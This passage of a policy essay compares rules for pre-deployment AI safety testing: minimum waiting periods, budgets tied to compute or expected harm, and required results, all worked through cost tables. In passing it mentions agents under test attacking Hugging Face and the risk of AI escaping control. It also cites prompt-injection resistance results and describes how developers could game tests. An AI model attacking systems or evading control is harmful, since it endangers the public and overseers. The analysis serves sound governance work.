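For some models, even the shorter waits would give outside testers more time than they have had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled mostly by an AI model and partly checked by hand, includes these examples:

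| Model | Outside tester | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 4 weeks, including 3 weeks of evaluation |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Of these, only METR's access to GPT-5 reached the 20 business days in the EU code. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. The developers' own staff may have tested all these models for longer, and many companies don't disclose how much time they allow.

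A minimum period guarantees time for experts to think, for engineers to repair failures and for testers to attack the model again. A larger budget can't buy that time at short notice. The period also applies to competitors, so no company falls behind them by waiting.

But a required testing period doesn't determine how much searching gets done. At $150 an hour, 20 business days of testing cost $24,000 with one tester and $1.2 million with 50. A developer could satisfy the rule with a tiny team, or give outside testers so little usage that they spent most of the time waiting for the model to respond.

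The period also costs the same whatever is at stake. If each day of delay costs $1 million, 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, cost $28 million, which is seven times the harm that the translation model could do. The same delay could be worth it for the agent, with $1,000 million at stake, if the testers needed the time.

Amodei's proposal would slow AI progress only modestly, according to two estimates. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers would continue with the best model already in use,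 which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling and are very uncertain.

Critics who want AI development to slow down consider this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the proposal to a driver slowing from 90 km/h to 85 near a cliff in thick fog. For testing, the small effect is an advantage, because developers give up little progress for the extra days. Fourteen calendar days contain ten business days, which is half the time the EU code recommends and the same time METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

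### When the clock should start

A rule that delays only public release leaves a company free to use a dangerous model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that thieves could steal a model that is only in storage, and recommends testing for dangerous abilities earlier. The attack on Hugging Face by agents still under test makes it hard to dispute that models can be dangerous before release.

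The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would instead start the 60 days only once the public has the model, according to a summary of his argument in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). Patel reasons that using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a company that isn't confident enough to release it shouldn't use it for that either. Under his version, millions of users would add to the search for failures before the company relied on the model for research. It would also encourage early release, which is dangerous if the worst failure is one that a user would want, such as instructions for a weapon.

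Misuse by the public begins at release, but agents can cause damage earlier, so a single testing period can't cover both risks well unless it starts before either kind of use.

### A budget tied to expected harm

Searching is meant to prevent harm, so a rule could require a developer to spend a percentage of the harm it would expect without a search. Economists' models of security spending lead to this idea, but they don't support a fixed percentage. The table extends the earlier two-curve example to stakes of $10 billion.

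| Expected harm without a search ($ million) | Best budget, exponential curve | Best budget, hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

A flat rate of 9% of expected harm would be right for the smallest stakes on the hyperbolic curve, but at $1,000 million it would require $90 million of searching, about three times too much. The rate could instead fall in brackets as expected harm rises. A developer might have to spend 9% of the first $100 million of expected harm and 2.4% of the next $900 million on searching, which would match the hyperbolic curve at both $100 million and $1,000 million.

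A flat percentage does suit the pattern in software fuzzing, where each tenfold increase in effort finds one more bug. Regulators would therefore need some idea of how quickly new failures become harder to find before choosing the rates, and there is little evidence on this for language models.

A rule based on expected harm also needs someone to estimate that harm. The developer knows the model best but saves money by guessing low. On the hyperbolic curve, a company that reports $100 million when the true figure is $1,000 million cuts its search spending from $30.6 million to $9 million, and the remaining expected harm rises from about $32 million to $100 million. A government agency has less reason to guess low, but it may lack the staff or access to make a good estimate.

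For its own proposals, the AI Futures Project recommends a group of independent risk assessors with the same access as employees. Each would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The assessors would have to estimate the risk in advance, because measuring the harm after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it.

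Averages of this kind depend heavily on the most worried assessor. Suppose three equally weighted assessors estimate the expected harm from a model at $100 million, $300 million and $2,000 million. The average is $800 million, and the best hyperbolic budget is about $27 million. If the company gets the third assessor removed, the average falls to $200 million and the budget to about $13 million. A company could afford to spend a lot on lawyers to have an assessor removed, so the government should choose the assessors and fix their terms before anyone knows what they will conclude.

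Making developers fully liable for harm would tie their budgets to the expected harm without any formula, except for losses larger than they could pay. For those losses, an official estimate of expected harm is more useful, despite its errors. But even a perfect estimate would set only the size of the budget, and a developer could still spend it on tests that find nothing.

### A required result

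A regulator could specify what the search has to show, rather than set a budget, and let the developer find the cheapest way to show it. The developer might have to show that the remaining risk is below a set limit, or that breaking the model would cost at least a set amount.

The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best rule in principle. As an example, it suggests that each company should keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month, which it acknowledges is enormously high. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to 1 in a billion per flight hour. A monthly ceiling also allows risk to accumulate. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40% after about 17 months and 66% after three years.

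A rule that requires a result, such as a minimum cost to break the model, gives developers credit for every method of reducing risk. These include monitoring their agents, closing suspicious accounts and choosing a safer design that costs more to run. A spending rule gives no credit for any of them. In the earlier example, closing suspicious accounts cut the necessary search from $30,000 to $3,000. Requiring a result also ties the size of the search to what the testers find, because a model that breaks easily needs more work than one that holds up.

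It is hard to prove that a model meets a limit on expected harm. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) discusses rules that require a company to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case of this kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Westover also argues that checking each deployment is too narrow, because thieves could steal a company's discoveries and do harm with them even if the company never releases a dangerous model.

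These objections are strong for the risk that AI escapes human control, which testers can't measure by repeated trials, but much weaker for a defined kind of misuse. For example, several teams can try to get a model to write working attack software, record what each success cost them and compare the average with a legal minimum. Their figure would be imprecise, but an auditor could check the evidence behind it.

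A developer could still manipulate such a test, most easily by hiring weak attackers. GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections but far fewer of the attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training, so the same model could pass or fail depending on the attacks used. The regulator or an independent evaluator should therefore choose the attackers.

Developers could also pass a test by repeating it until they get the result they want. Suppose the law allows a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and a model passes if 3,000 independent attempts produce no failure. A model exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time. If the developer can run the test 20 times and report only the best run, it has a 64% chance of passing. At 10 cents an attempt, all 20 runs cost $6,000. To prevent this, developers would have to register each test before running it and report every result, as drug companies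 do with clinical trials.

Showing that a system meets the same threshold can also be cheap for a chatbot and unaffordable for an agent, because each attempt at a long agent task costs much more than a single prompt. A legal threshold should therefore depend on how much damage each kind of failure does. For rare failures of expensive agents, regulators may have to accept other evidence, such as strict limits on what the agent has permission to do.

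### The four rules applied to three models

The table adds a third model to the translator and the agent. A small developer trained it for $20 million, and without a search its failures would do $100 million of expected harm. For all three models, the remaining harm follows the hyperbolic curve. Each cell gives search spending, then in brackets the total of spending and remaining harm, in millions of dollars. The table ignores the cost of delay.

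| Rule | Translator, $4 million at stake | Agent, $1,000 million at stake | Small developer's model, $100 million at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible budget | 1 (3) | 30.6 (62.2) | 9 (19) |
| 2% of training cost | 10 (10.4) | 10 (100.9) | 0.4 (71.8) |
| 20 business days with ten testers | 0.24 (3.5) | 0.24 (807) | 0.24 (80.9) |
| 5% of expected harm | 0.2 (3.5) | 50 (69.6) | 5 (21.7) |
| Remaining harm of at most $10 million | 0 (4) | 99 (109) | 9 (19) |

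Training cost gives poor budgets in all three cases. The minimum period works worst for the agent, because ten people can't do $30 million of searching in a month. They might achieve much more with automated attackers, but the rule wouldn't require the developer to provide them.

The harm-based rule comes closest to the best total overall, even with a flat rate, but the table assumes the harm estimates are correct. If the assessors put the agent's stakes at $100 million, its developer would spend $5 million and the total cost would be about $172 million, far more than under the compute rule. The harm-based rule works well if the estimate is within a factor of two or three, but fails if it is ten times too low.

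The ceiling on remaining harm happens to be ideal for the small developer but is much too strict for the agent. A ceiling of $30 million would be nearly ideal for the agent, but the small developer would then stop searching after spending $2.3 million, bringing its total of search spending and remaining harm to about $32 million. On the exponential curve, a single ceiling would suit all three models much better, because the best search leaves the same $2 million of harm whenever the stakes justify more than a minimal search. A regulator who doesn't know the curve can't be sure that one ceiling is right for everyone.

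### Combining the rules

Training compute is more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding how much to spend on examining them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes compute thresholds as imperfect but among the best options available for identifying models that may be high-risk and triggering further scrutiny. Flagging a safe model for a first review costs much less than requiring a full search of it. If a first review costs $200,000, the translator's developer would pay only that instead of $10 million for a full search it doesn't need.

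If a threshold applies to each model separately, developers have a reason to stay just below it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a trigger based on what a company spends each year on AI research or computing. This would cover a developer that trained five models slightly under the limit, or one that built a small model from a large one's answers. It would miss a small company with one dangerous model. A sensible rule would therefore cover any developer that met either threshold or whose model showed a specified dangerous ability.

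For a model that the review identified as dangerous, the regulator could then require specific results for the failures that testers can measure, such as a minimum cost to get the model's help with a cyberattack. Where testers can't measure the risk, the regulator could instead set a minimum budget based on the bracketed harm rates. It could combine either requirement with a minimum period for outside evaluators. This would add little delay if the evaluators worked while the developer was making its own repairs, then did a short final round on the finished version.

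The government would also need the power to stop a release when the results were bad, as Amodei proposes. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions to be unavoidable because people are poor at assessing these risks, but still prefers them to letting the companies decide. Clear requirements for the measurable failures would at least leave fewer decisions to judgement alone.

Whatever the minimum is, complying with it should not protect a developer from paying for harm. Suppose the law requires the agent's developer to spend $10 million, when $30.6 million would be best. If compliance ended its liability, the developer would have little reason to spend more. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that following AI legislation should not shield companies from liability, and that federal rules should mainly be a floor that states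 can raise. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Keeping developers liable matters more for budget rules than for most others, since any fixed number is likely to be too low for some models.

### The burden on small developers

Fixed requirements burden small companies most. A $5 million testing programme adds 1% to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train, and 25% to the cost of one that took $20 million. A required waiting period burdens small companies less, because a company with few sales loses little income by launching a month later. It must still pay its staff for that month, though, which may be hard for a start-up with little cash.

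California's law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That spares small companies a lot of paperwork, and most of their models probably pose little risk. But victims suffer the same harm whatever the size of the company. The small developer in the table should spend $9 million searching for failures, almost half of what it spent on training. If the law exempted it and it did no search, the expected harm would be $100 million.

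Many small developers adapt a model that a larger company has already searched for failures. They could reuse that company's test results and look only for failures that their own changes might have introduced, such as safeguards weakened by further training. The larger company would have to share its results, and a safe harbour for repaired failures would encourage it to do so.

A developer that trains a dangerous model from scratch has no such shortcut. If it can't afford the $9 million search, a public fund could pay for it. But even the best search leaves $10 million of expected harm on top of its cost, so a model worth less than $19 million to society should stay unreleased, whoever pays.
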